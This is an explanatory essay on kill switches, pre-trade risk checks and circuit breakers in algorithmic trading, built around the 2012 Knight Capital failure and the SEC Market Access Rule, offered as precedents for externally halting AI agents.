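# Kill switches, market-access controls and circuit breakers in algorithmic trading as precedents for stopping AI agents

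## How automated orders reach a market, and where they can be stopped

In algorithmic trading, a computer program buys and sells securities. The program chooses when to send an order, for how many shares, at what price and to which market, and it can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one. That speed makes small mistakes expensive. Unlike a clerk who types a wrong number once, a faulty program may repeat the same bad trade until somebody stops it.

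No one should rely on a faulty program to stop itself, so since the late 1980s regulators and exchanges have built up a set of forced halts. A forced halt is a stop that someone outside an automated system imposes on it, without relying on the system to carry it out. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by acting on external systems, for example by making payments, sending messages or changing databases. Builders of AI agents now need something similar to forced halts, because an agent can also do a great deal before anyone checks on it.

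### From the customer to the exchange

In an example from FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025), someone uses a phone app to buy 25 shares of a listed company at $10 each. (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the private body that oversees US brokerage firms.) The order goes first to a broker-dealer, a US firm registered to trade securities for customers or for itself. The firm checks the order against its legal obligations and its own policies, usually by software alone, then either fills the order itself or sends it on. The order may go to an exchange, to an alternative trading system (an electronic venue that brings buyers and sellers together without an exchange's regulatory duties), or to a wholesale broker-dealer, which often sells from its own inventory and can pass the order along again.

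Market access, the ability to send orders directly to an exchange or other trading venue, normally comes through a broker-dealer because an exchange takes orders only from its members. Some customers want that access for their own software, and a hedge fund, for example, may send orders to the exchange under its broker's identification. Some of these orders once bypassed all of the broker's checks, a practice traders called "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010 and expected it to nearly eliminate the practice, according to *Rule 15c3-5*, an SEC guide for small firms.

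Routing software sends a 25-share order whole but usually splits an order for 10,000 shares into smaller ones. One exchange may have 300 shares on offer at the best price and another 500, and a single order for the full amount would show everyone that a large buyer had arrived. The customer's whole order is the parent order, and the smaller orders the software sends out are child orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes one such router at a large US broker-dealer. It received parent orders from other parts of the firm's trading platform and sent one or more child orders to outside venues, depending on how many shares were available there.

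Once a parent order is split, the trading system has to count the shares that the child orders have bought and stop sending more when the parent order is complete. Knight lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its router kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. A check placed before the router covers only the parent order, so it misses any fault in the splitting.

Each child order enters the exchange through a gateway, the component every order must pass through to reach the outside system. The exchange's matching engine then pairs it with an order from the other side, creating a trade. The trade is then settled, meaning that shares are exchanged for money. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) runs the central systems for clearing and settling US securities trades. Its *The Lifecycle of a Trade* describes the process when settlement took two business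 days; it now takes one. DTCC's clearing house confirms the details with both firms and becomes the counterparty to each, so that the trade completes even if one of them cannot pay. According to DTCC, the clearing house also nets each firm's trades into a single position before the shares move.

That guarantee benefits the market but doesn't help a firm whose software has just bought something by mistake. Exchanges cancel some plainly erroneous trades, but a firm can't count on that. A forced halt has to act before the order is matched, because afterwards the firm is responsible for the trade.

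### Positions and exposure

A position is what a firm holds in a security at a given moment. It is long if the firm owns the shares and short if the firm has sold shares it still has to deliver. Exposure is the money at risk from both the firm's positions and its outstanding orders, which the market may fill at any time.

Suppose a firm has bought 4,000 shares at $10 and has orders out for 6,000 more at the same price. Its position is worth $40,000 and its exposure is $100,000. A limit that counts only positions would leave out the $60,000 in open orders, so a fast program could send many orders before the first fills counted toward the limit.

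One way to total a firm's trading is the New York Stock Exchange's gross credit measure, defined in its risk control specification (NYSE, 2025). It multiplies price by quantity for every order and sums the results across all securities for the day. A firm can cap open orders, executed orders, or the two together. Purchases and sales both count as positive amounts, so a firm that buys $1 million of stock and sells it again for $1 million has no position left but has used $2 million of its limit. Gross credit therefore overstates the money at risk, but it is a fairly good alarm for a program that has begun buying and selling the same securities repeatedly, because the total keeps climbing while the net position stays near zero.

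### Four places to stop the flow

An order can first be stopped by a pre-trade control, an automatic check that it must pass before it reaches the market. In the US, the broker-dealer operates this check, and the Market Access Rule requires the firm to keep control of its financial controls even when a customer's software generates the orders. Exchanges offer further checks. NYSE's optional ones cover an order's number of shares, its dollar value and its size relative to the stock's average daily volume. Another compares each order with the one before it and refuses further copies once the count within a window of half a second to ten seconds reaches the firm's limit. NYSE also has a compulsory price check. During the main session, it refuses by default any order to buy a stock trading above $50 at a price 3% or more above the best current offer.

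In the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2023), NYSE estimated that its existing and proposed risk checks would together delay an order by significantly less than one microsecond. Every order goes through the checks, including orders from firms that have set no limits. Hyannis Port Research, which sells competing controls, had questioned applying them to every order. NYSE replied with an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that if the checks delayed only the firms that chose to use them, every firm would have a reason not to use them.

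A check can either refuse an order outright (a hard block) or hold it until a person decides whether to release it (a soft warning). A soft warning therefore works at that person's speed. Most of what FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends for soft warnings concerns how staff handle them. Firms should write down the steps staff must take, require staff to record why they released an order, and have a supervisor separately review those reasons.

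Checks on single orders can miss the combined effect of many orders. Five hundred small, sensibly priced orders can each pass and together cause a disaster. Price checks can also fail when a large order is split into child orders, because each may look reasonable against a price that the earlier ones have already pushed up. FINRA suggests fixing the benchmark price when the first child order goes out and comparing the later ones with it.

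A cumulative limit applies to the total across orders, usually as a capital threshold, a preset ceiling on exposure beyond which the control refuses new orders. The broker-dealer sets one for itself and one for each customer. At NYSE, the clearing firm, which settles the trading firm's trades, can add its own limit if the trading firm consents, and the exchange enforces whichever is stricter. The exchange sends warnings when the total reaches 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit. At 100%, it sends only a notification, blocks new orders, or blocks new orders and cancels most open ones, depending on what the firm chose beforehand.

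This stop is slower than a check on each order because NYSE calculates gross credit in a separate process, outside the path that orders take. One or more orders can therefore execute before the block takes effect. NYSE advises firms to limit the excess with single-order checks. If no order may exceed $1 million and three get through late, the overshoot is at most $3 million. Cboe, another exchange operator, has also calculated firm-wide limits on its options exchanges outside the matching engine, but FX News Group's *Cboe Options Exchanges introduce optional risk limit control enhancements* describes a version without that gap, which firms could test from March 30, 2026.

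An exchange's cumulative limit also doesn't cover a firm's trading elsewhere. Each exchange in the NYSE group calculates its total separately, so a firm could stay under its limit on every one of them and be far over in total. Only the broker-dealer has the figures from every exchange, yet FINRA still finds firms that rely on several stand-alone control systems and never consider them together.

A kill switch is a blunter control. It blocks new orders from a chosen source and usually cancels that source's open orders, but leaves existing positions in place. The source can be a whole firm or, through a sub-identifier, one trading desk, strategy or customer. At NYSE, the trading firm operates the switch, and its clearing firm can too with consent. Only the firm that applied a block can lift it. The switch has no built-in price or total that triggers it, so someone must decide to use it or the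 firm must write software to send the command. The block is electronic, so nearly all the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding to act. NYSE also advises users to check the monitoring screen afterwards to confirm that the block is in place, whatever acknowledgement or error message they received.

The last place to stop automated orders is the circuit breaker, an exchange rule that pauses trading in one security or the whole market after a set price move. It applies to everyone, and no trading firm can opt out. In the US, for most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous close pauses all stock trading for 15 minutes. Single stocks also have price bands, moving ranges outside which trades may not take place. These controls are automatic, but a circuit breaker acts only after prices have moved and other people have traded at them. Its great advantage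 is that it works even when nobody yet knows whose software is at fault. Exchange volatility controls and pre-trade risk management need each other, and the futures industry body FIA (2024) covers both in one set of best practices.

### The same four stops for an AI agent

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function such as sending a payment or editing a file. It gets access to those functions with credentials, such as keys and passwords. Each trading control therefore has a rough counterpart for AI agents.

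| Trading control | Counterpart for an AI agent | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade control on each order | Check on each tool call | One action, before it takes effect |
| Capital threshold | Budget for money, actions or computing time | Further actions once the total is too high |
| Kill switch | Revoked credentials | Everything further from one agent |
| Circuit breaker | Platform-wide suspension | All agents on the platform, faulty or not |

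FINRA, a US securities regulator, told brokerage firms that autonomous AI agents may need new kinds of oversight, including tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can reach, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Both are much easier if every action goes through one gateway, as every order at an exchange does.

The analogy between trading and AI agents is weakest in the top row of the table. An order consists of a few fields, such as a security, a quantity and a price, which a computer can check against limits almost instantly. A tool call may contain a page of prose or a program, and a computer can't decide whether an email should be sent by comparing numbers. The other three rows depend less on understanding the action, so they apply more easily to AI agents.

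### A short chronology

- 1988: US exchanges adopt market-wide circuit breakers in response to the crash of October 1987.
- May 6, 2010: In the "flash crash", US share prices plunge and largely recover within the hour. Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) examines the part that very fast trading may have played.
- November 3, 2010: The SEC adopts the Market Access Rule, and publishes it on November 15 as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).
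- August 1, 2012: Knight Capital's router floods the market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes.
- January 3, 2018: EU law begins to require a kill switch of firms that trade by algorithm.

The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, although people sometimes describe it as the SEC's response to that failure. The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, so that didn't prompt it either. Broker-dealers had to comply with most of the rule from July 14, 2011, and with a few postponed requirements from November 30 of that year, eight months before Knight's failure. By the SEC's account, Knight had been breaking the rule since the first compliance date. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

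## How Knight Capital failed to stop its own software

In 2011 and 2012, about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares went through Knight Capital, a broker-dealer. Its order-routing program, SMARS, ran on eight servers and accounted for about 1% of the market or more. On August 1, 2012, one of those servers began sending orders that no customer had asked for, and kept sending them for about 45 minutes. The SEC's order against the firm describes the morning in enough detail to work out which controls could have stopped the orders sooner.

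### Old code behind a reused flag

The New York Stock Exchange was due to launch its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme to attract individual investors with better prices, on August 1. The SEC had approved it on July 3, which left trading firms about four weeks before the launch. Firms also had other changes to deal with, as NYSE had changed its trading rules 35 times that year, mostly in minor ways, according to Gandel's *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012).

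Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. An order could still start Power Peg if it carried a certain setting, called a flag, switched to "yes". Knight's programmers reused that flag for the new retail code, assuming that Power Peg would be gone by the time anyone set it.

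After that, a flag set to "yes" started the retail code on updated servers and Power Peg on servers that still had the old software.

Power Peg originally had its own stop, a running count that the router used to determine when a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function earlier in the SMARS code so that another application could use it, which disconnected the count from Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards, and because nobody was using it, the fault stayed hidden for seven years.

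If a customer orders 500 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time, a working router sends five child orders, receives five confirmations and stops. A router that doesn't count the shares bought keeps sending orders after the fifth. Each extra order looks normal on its own and is wrong only because the first five already bought the 500 shares.

Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event.

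*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) blames a deployment script that failed silently when its connections dropped, but the SEC's findings mention only the technician's omission. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) quotes Knight's first account, which put the installation on August 1. The SEC found that Knight installed the software in stages, which is worse for Knight because the eighth server may have differed from the other seven for several days, and a comparison of the servers would have shown it.

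### Ninety-seven e-mails before the open

The first signs of trouble came before the market opened, as SMARS processed some customer orders that were for the early trading session but also qualified for the new program. At about 8:01 a.m., another Knight system began to generate e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By the time regular trading began at 9:30, it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight employees.

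Nobody at Knight acted on these messages. The firm had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them as they came in. The messages contained the name of the faulty code, but nobody used them when the technology team was searching for the fault after the market opened.

Knight had never made it anyone's job to respond to e-mails of this kind. According to the SEC, a procedure that built them into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the e-mails "automated alerts" and lists discipline in handling alerts among the lessons of the case, which makes the missing procedure sound like carelessness by whoever was on duty.

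### What happened after 9:30

At the open, the seven updated servers handled the new retail orders correctly. The eighth received orders with the same flag and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders in rapid sequence for each parent order.

The exchanges reported every trade back to Knight as usual, and one part of Knight's order-handling system used those reports to register correctly that the parent orders were complete. That information should have stopped the router, SMARS, but the system did not pass it on, and the function that had once kept count for Power Peg was now elsewhere in the code.

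The 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Each customer order produced nearly 19,000 executions on average. The average execution was for about 100 shares, so even a sensible limit on the size of a single order would have let practically all of this trading through.

Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. These unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion. The firm's shareholders' equity, meaning its assets minus its liabilities, was $1.4 billion in September 2011 (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

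In 75 of the stocks, Knight made up more than 20% of the trading volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, its share was above half and the price moved by more than 10%. Wizzard Software rose from a close of $3.50 the night before to above $14, according to the news report *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* reports that the exchange cancelled only trades at prices 30% or more away from the opening price, and that six of the 140 securities it reviewed qualified.

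Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million, a figure that many accounts still use. In its results for the quarter, it reported a total of $461.1 million before tax, including $457.6 million in trading losses. The firm's revenue in the same quarter of 2011 had been $397.4 million. Knight survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million on August 6, in return for most of the company.

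### The controls Knight had and the ones it lacked

Knight checked orders for mistakes in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled some orders internally. All of these checks came before the router, so they applied only to the 212 parent orders, which were genuine customer requests.

SMARS had one price control, which kept the limit prices of a parent order and its child orders within 9.5% of the best market price when the parent order arrived. The control did not apply to orders received before the open for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. It probably would not have helped much anyway. The SEC linked Knight's trading to price moves above 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks, so in most of them the bad orders would have stayed within the 9.5% limit.

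The first missing control the SEC mentioned was a comparison between the orders entering SMARS and the orders leaving it. A simple version would refuse any child order that would bring the parent order's total, counting shares already traded and shares in open child orders, above the number the customer asked for. In the 500-share example, it would refuse the sixth child order.

The comparison needs no information about Power Peg, flags or servers, and it would catch a fault nobody had anticipated. But its count has to be separate from the code it checks. Power Peg's count was part of the router, and an ordinary change to the router disabled the count without anyone noticing.

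A check at the router's exit could also have caught short-sale violations. Many of the orders were to sell shares Knight did not own. US rules require a firm to mark such orders as short and, before selling, to have borrowed the shares or have good reason to think it can borrow them. Knight did neither for the unintended orders.

Further along, Knight had limits on how much some of its trading groups could hold, but they counted only positions and ignored open orders. It also had no total for the whole firm that would automatically block new orders. (The Market Access Rule required one.)

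Knight used an account called the 33 Account to temporarily hold several kinds of positions, including trades that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. On August 1, every surplus trade SMARS made was of this kind, and these trades began accumulating in the account at the open. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million, counting long and short positions together, but the limit was not connected to any control on trading, so SMARS kept trading as before when the account exceeded it.

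In one of Knight's trading groups, certain strategies shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. Knight had not built a similar automatic shutdown for the router or for the firm as a whole.

That left Knight relying on people to watch PMON, its main risk-monitoring tool, which displayed positions after the trades had taken place. PMON could not block orders and sent no automatic warnings about the firm's exposure. It also did not display limits, so anyone checking the 33 Account had to remember that its limit was $2 million. When trading was heavy, PMON fell behind and its figures became inaccurate.

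Even so, senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account at the open. They could not tell where the positions came from, because the account mixed trades from several sources.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier. Over a weekend in October 2011, it used test data in a disaster-recovery drill. On Monday morning, the desk that acted as lead market maker, posting prices at which it would buy and sell particular stocks, was still generating automated quotes from the test data. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

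Knight made three changes in response. It restricted the system to market hours, added a line about test data to a checklist, and made the system stop quoting automatically after an execution. The automatic stop was strict, but Knight applied it only to the system that had just failed and did not ask whether other systems might send bad orders for other reasons. A firm-wide limit on exposure would have applied regardless of which system sent the orders or why. The SEC criticised Knight for changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring."

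### Removing the new code spread the fault

Some Knight employees and NYSE officials saw the erratic orders within minutes of the open and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers, as Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. NYSE's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes".

Knight had no procedure for what to do next. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, which tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg News that staff looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened.

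During this search, they removed the new retail code from the seven servers where it was working. This must have seemed sensible, because the trouble had started the same morning the code was introduced, and going back to the previous version is a standard response to a bad software release.

The old software Knight had gone back to was safe only as long as nobody set the flag, but customers' orders were still arriving with it set to "yes". With the retail code gone, the flag started Power Peg on those seven servers too, and new parent orders set off the same endless trading that had begun on the eighth server.

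*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends "automated rollback" as one lesson from the Knight case. If that means automatically restoring the router's previous software, it would have repeated what Knight's staff did, but faster. A rollback would have helped if it had also cleared the flag from incoming orders or first cut the servers off from the market. Cutting them off would by itself have stopped new trades from adding to the losses, whatever the cause.

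The SEC objected to the lack of guidance as well as to the missing software. In its view, Knight's technology staff needed clear instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without them, somebody had to decide on the spot, using a screen that showed delayed data, whether to switch off a router that carried at least 1% of US share trading. Knight did not explain at the time, even to its own employees, why switching it off was delayed, so it is hard to know whether anyone considered doing so and decided against it.

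It is also not entirely clear who stopped the orders. The SEC refers to the time when Knight stopped sending them, but a Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), gives the NYSE a larger role. Unnamed people told the Journal that NYSE officials first called Knight at about 9:35 and had to call several times before they decided to shut the firm off.

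### How quickly a stop had to work

Averaged over the 45 minutes, the SEC's totals come to about 1,480 executions and $2.5 million of new positions per second. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. The table shows how much would have built up by various times if the router had traded at a steady rate.

| Time after the open | Executions | Long and short positions together | Proportionate loss |
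|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,480 | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 10 seconds | 14,800 | $25 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | 444,000 | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

At this rate, the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit after about 0.8 seconds. No one can read a number, recognise that it is too high and press a button in that time.

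The actual rate varied, though. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues describe a New York Times analysis in which trading volume on the exchange that morning was 12% above the average of the previous seven days in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The difference peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater than the average. Volume was close to normal again at 10:15.

These figures cover everyone's trading, so they give only a rough idea of Knight's. They suggest that Knight's positions grew slowly at first and much faster later. The fault spreading from one server to eight could explain this pattern, but that is only a guess because the SEC does not say when Knight removed the new code.

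A slower start would have given people a little more time. If the positions had at first grown at only a hundredth of the average rate, the account would have reached its limit after about 80 seconds. Someone watching that account on an up-to-date screen that showed the limit might just have caught it, but Knight's screen was delayed and showed no limit.

The loss per minute is also only a rough average. It spreads the final loss evenly over the 45 minutes, but part of that loss came afterwards, when Knight sold the unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount. The figure is good enough for comparing a stop after one minute with a stop after 45, but it doesn't show how much Knight had lost by 9:31.

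### What people could have done in time

Knight's staff had their best chances to catch the problem before the market opened on August 1. A second technician could have compared the eight servers at any time until that morning, and reading one of the 97 e-mails would have taken a few seconds. Both checks suited people because the software was not yet making 1,480 trades a second, but someone had to be told to do them.

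After the market opened, a person could still have prevented most of the damage. If Knight had disconnected SMARS at 9:35, when NYSE reportedly first called, it would have lost about $51 million, assuming losses grew at a steady rate. That is a ninth of the actual loss, and the slow start suggests the figure would have been lower still. Knight had ended 2011 with $468 million in cash and could probably have paid for a loss of that size without a rescue. David Lauer, a former trader at a high-speed firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him.

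To disconnect at 9:35, someone at Knight would have needed the authority to do it and permission to act without knowing the cause. The permission was probably harder to get. Throughout that morning, Knight's staff tried to understand the fault before stopping it, and finding the cause took them far longer than noticing that something was wrong.

Only an automatic control between the router and the market could have kept the account near its $2 million limit. Even if a person had reacted within ten seconds, $25 million would have gone through at the average rate. The comparison of orders in and orders out would have acted first, on the first surplus child order for each of the 212 parent orders. A firm-wide exposure limit would have acted later, at whatever total Knight had chosen, but it would also have covered faults that the comparison misses, such as a parent order that was wrong to begin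 with.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure by the degree of automation and the money exposed. It takes the early estimate of Knight's loss, $440 million, sets automation at 0.9 and maximum exposure at $500 million, and gets a failure chance of about 98% for each software deployment. The paper concludes that the deployment process was the dominant risk.

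The 98% comes almost entirely from the $500 million figure. Knight's positions reached $6.65 billion, and with that figure the same formula gives about 7%. Neither percentage measures how often Knight's deployments failed, because both are based on a single deployment already known to have failed. Better deployment would have prevented this accident, but the amount exposed is the only term in the formula that Knight could have set in advance without predicting which server a technician would miss. It could have done this by connecting its limits to its router.

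## Where to put the check: the SEC Market Access Rule

Knight checked orders too early in their path, and its limits were not connected to the router. The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) already applied to both faults in 2012. The SEC had written it mainly because brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges in the broker's name, in some cases without anyone at the broker checking them.

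### Trading under a broker's name

Every order at an exchange carries an identifier for the member firm behind it, and that firm is legally responsible for the trade, whoever decided to make it. In 2010, the SEC described two ways that brokers let customers use their identifiers. With direct market access, the customer's orders passed through the broker's own systems before reaching the exchange. With sponsored access, orders bypassed those systems, though they might still pass through a filter elsewhere. Sponsored access without any filter was called "naked" or "unfiltered" access.

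Customers wanted to avoid the broker's systems because they added delay, and funds with valuable strategies would rather not show them to their brokers. Lending out identifiers also saved money. Exchanges give discounts to members that trade a lot, so several firms trading under one identifier could earn a discount that none would have earned alone.

The research firm Aite Group estimated that naked access made up 38% of daily US share trading. Lime Brokerage told the SEC that estimates ran from 10% to 38%, so nobody seems to have had a reliable count.

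The broker was responsible for these orders but might not know about them. To show how quickly the danger could grow, the SEC imagined a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. A single order is worth only $6,000, but if the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The SEC did not claim that the real cases it cited involved naked access. In September 2009, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limit. A year earlier, a flood of mistaken orders from one firm had briefly pushed Google's share price down by 93%. These cases are better evidence for checking orders in general than for banning naked access.

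Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk. The SEC feared that competition would force them to offer it anyway, since customers who wanted speed could go elsewhere. This pressure is probably the best argument for a rule that binds every broker.

### What the broker must control

The rule applies to any broker-dealer that can send orders directly to an exchange or an alternative trading system, about 1,375 firms by the SEC's estimate. Exchanges admit only registered brokers as members, so every order at an exchange comes through a firm the rule covers. Alternative trading systems may also admit traders who aren't registered brokers. The SEC's first draft did not cover those traders' orders, but the final rule requires the system's operator to check them.

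The rule covers a broker's trading for itself as well as its customers' trading. It also covers the quotes that market makers post, according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person may check it by hand. If an electronic system plays any part in the trade, the check must be automatic.

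The rule lists six specific duties:

| The broker must | Example | When the control acts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse orders that would exceed a customer's credit threshold or the firm's own capital threshold | A customer who has used $9.9 million of a $10 million limit sends an order for $200,000 | Before the order leaves |
| Refuse orders that look mistaken in price or size, or look like duplicates | Someone wants 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000 | Before the order leaves |
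| Refuse orders that break a rule applying at the moment of entry | An order arrives for a stock in which the exchange has halted trading | Before the order leaves |
| Refuse orders in securities that the firm or customer may not trade | A firm without the qualification to trade options sends an options order | Before the order leaves |
| Keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems | Someone the broker has not approved tries to log in | Before the order exists |
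| Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Staff see which customer made each trade | After the trade |

Brokers have to count orders toward the thresholds as they send them. Goldman Sachs asked the SEC to let brokers count only completed trades and block further orders once those exceeded the limit. The SEC refused, because open orders also put the broker's money at risk. But it let brokers discount orders that rarely lead to trades, provided they keep checking the models behind the discount.

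A broker may enforce a customer's limit at each exchange instead of centrally, but it then has to divide the limit among them. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each. Each exchange's check counts only the orders sent there, so the broker has to assume that the customer has used up the rest of the limit elsewhere. It can't raise the $200,000 at one exchange even if the customer has traded little at the other four. A central check counts orders to all five, so the customer can use whatever remains of the limit at any of them.

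The requirement to block duplicate orders was more contentious in the rulemaking. Some trading firms deliberately send many nearly identical orders, and SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, worried that brokers would reject orders that weren't duplicates. NYSE wanted the SEC either to drop the requirement or to let brokers apply reasonable standards based on how their customers trade. The SEC kept it but agreed that a broker could be more tolerant with a high-speed trader than with an individual investor. This is awkward because repeated orders are the main sign that a program is stuck in a loop, and a high-speed trader's loop would do the most damage.

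The regulatory duties added only a requirement that an automatic check enforce existing trading rules before an order went out. Brokers already had to respect trading halts, for example, and find shares to borrow before a short sale.

### Direct and exclusive control

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of all these controls. This means its staff must be able to monitor them in real time and only the broker may adjust them, so a hedge fund cannot raise its own limit.

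The broker may buy the software from a vendor that is independent of the customer instead of writing it, and the system may run on the vendor's premises. The vendor may change a setting when the broker tells it to in a particular case, but not under a standing instruction.

The Managed Funds Association, a hedge fund trade body, objected to the independence condition, arguing that a customer's technology could work just as well as a broker's. Lime Brokerage suggested that a broker could buy the customer's system and lock the customer out of it. The SEC accepted that some customers had very good systems, but it barred brokers from relying on anything that a customer or its affiliates had designed, built or maintained, because customers would then be policing themselves. That appears to rule out Lime's idea. Even a vendor with separate owners does not count as independent if it has business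 ties to the customer that could interfere with its work.

This strictness also makes practical sense, because people who misunderstand something when they write a trading program are likely to build the same misunderstanding into its check. Customers can still add stricter checks of their own, as long as the broker doesn't rely on them.

Brokers may use the checks that exchanges offer, but they have to investigate how well those checks work. Deutsche Bank asked whether a broker could rely on the exchange's assurances unless a problem came to light, and the SEC said no.

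The SEC's original proposal would not have let brokers hand any control to another firm. Commenters pointed out that an order often passes through two or more brokers, and that the exchange member may know nothing about the person who placed it. That broker may see only a single pooled account, while another broker sees each customer.

The final rule therefore lets the broker with market access allocate some regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer. That firm must be able to run the controls more effectively because it has better access to the person placing the order and to that person's trading information. The broker must first investigate the firm thoroughly and then specify the controls in a written contract. In its answers, the SEC staff adds that the firm must not be trading for its own account and that existing clearing agreements are probably too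 vague to serve as the contract.

Checking whether an investment suits a customer and watching for wash sales, in which the same person is on both sides of a trade, are good candidates for allocation to another firm. Credit and capital thresholds and checks for mistaken orders are not, because the broker with market access takes on the immediate financial risk of every order. The broker also remains responsible for any control it allocates. It must keep reviewing the other firm's work and may not simply accept an assurance that the controls are working. According to the SEC staff, the same requirements apply when the other firm is a sister company.

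### Refusing an order and reporting it

Four of the six duties require a control that can reject an order, and a broker can't reject an order that never passes through a control it runs. This is why FINRA's *Market Access* describes naked access as effectively prohibited.

Suppose a broker sets a $10 million threshold for the SEC's hypothetical program, which sends orders worth $6 million a second. A control that can refuse orders starts doing so in under two seconds and keeps the total at or below $10 million. A monitoring screen with the same threshold raises an alarm at the same moment, but if someone takes a minute to respond, another $360 million of orders goes out. A control that refuses orders therefore lets the firm set its worst case in advance, rather than leaving it to depend on the program's speed and a person's response time. Knight's monitoring tool, PMON, gave even less protection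 because it sent no automatic alerts.

A false alarm on a screen wastes a minute of somebody's attention, but a control that wrongly refuses an order stops a genuine trade, perhaps one that would have reduced the firm's risk. Limits that block orders therefore need to be set more carefully than limits that only trigger an alert.

Some misconduct also can't be detected from a single order. Manipulation usually shows up as a pattern across many trades, and judging it may depend on what the trader intended. The rule leaves this to post-trade surveillance. Surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately, but the SEC allows them a reasonable time to analyze the reports. The SEC regarded the reports as a supplement to pre-trade checks.

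### The last point before the market

The rule's text requires brokers to "prevent the entry" of bad orders but doesn't specify where in their systems the check should be, so a broker might have thought that checking the customer's order was enough. In 2010 the SEC wrote that orders must pass the broker's controls immediately before they go to the exchange, but only while explaining an exception for certain routing services. The SEC was much plainer in its 2013 order against Knight, where it faulted the firm for lacking controls "at a point immediately prior to the submission of orders".

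A check cannot catch errors introduced after it runs. Suppose a customer orders 10,000 shares and the broker's limit is 20,000, so the order passes. The router then splits it into 100 child orders of 100 shares, and a fault makes it send each one three times. The firm has now sent orders for 30,000 shares, which the earlier check cannot stop. A separate count at the router's exit, which Knight lacked, would catch the excess. A check there would also cover orders that bypassed the earlier checks, such as those from a test program that someone had connected to the market by mistake.

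A child order may reach the last checkpoint with little information attached. The check there can't compare it with the parent order, or count it against the right customer's limit, unless earlier systems pass those details along. Earlier checks are still useful for questions that need the customer's whole request, but they can't replace the final one.

The exception for routing services follows the same logic. The SEC's Rule 611 requires exchanges to have procedures to avoid executing orders at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere, so they use routing brokers to send some orders to the exchange with the better price. Eight commenters complained that these orders would have to repeat all the checks they had just passed at another broker. The SEC agreed and excused the routing brokers from most of the rule, but it kept the check for mistaken and duplicate orders. This makes sense, because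 a customer's credit doesn't change on the way from one exchange to another, but the routing software could still send the order twice. If a routing broker goes beyond Rule 611 and makes new decisions about where to send orders, the full set of checks applies again.

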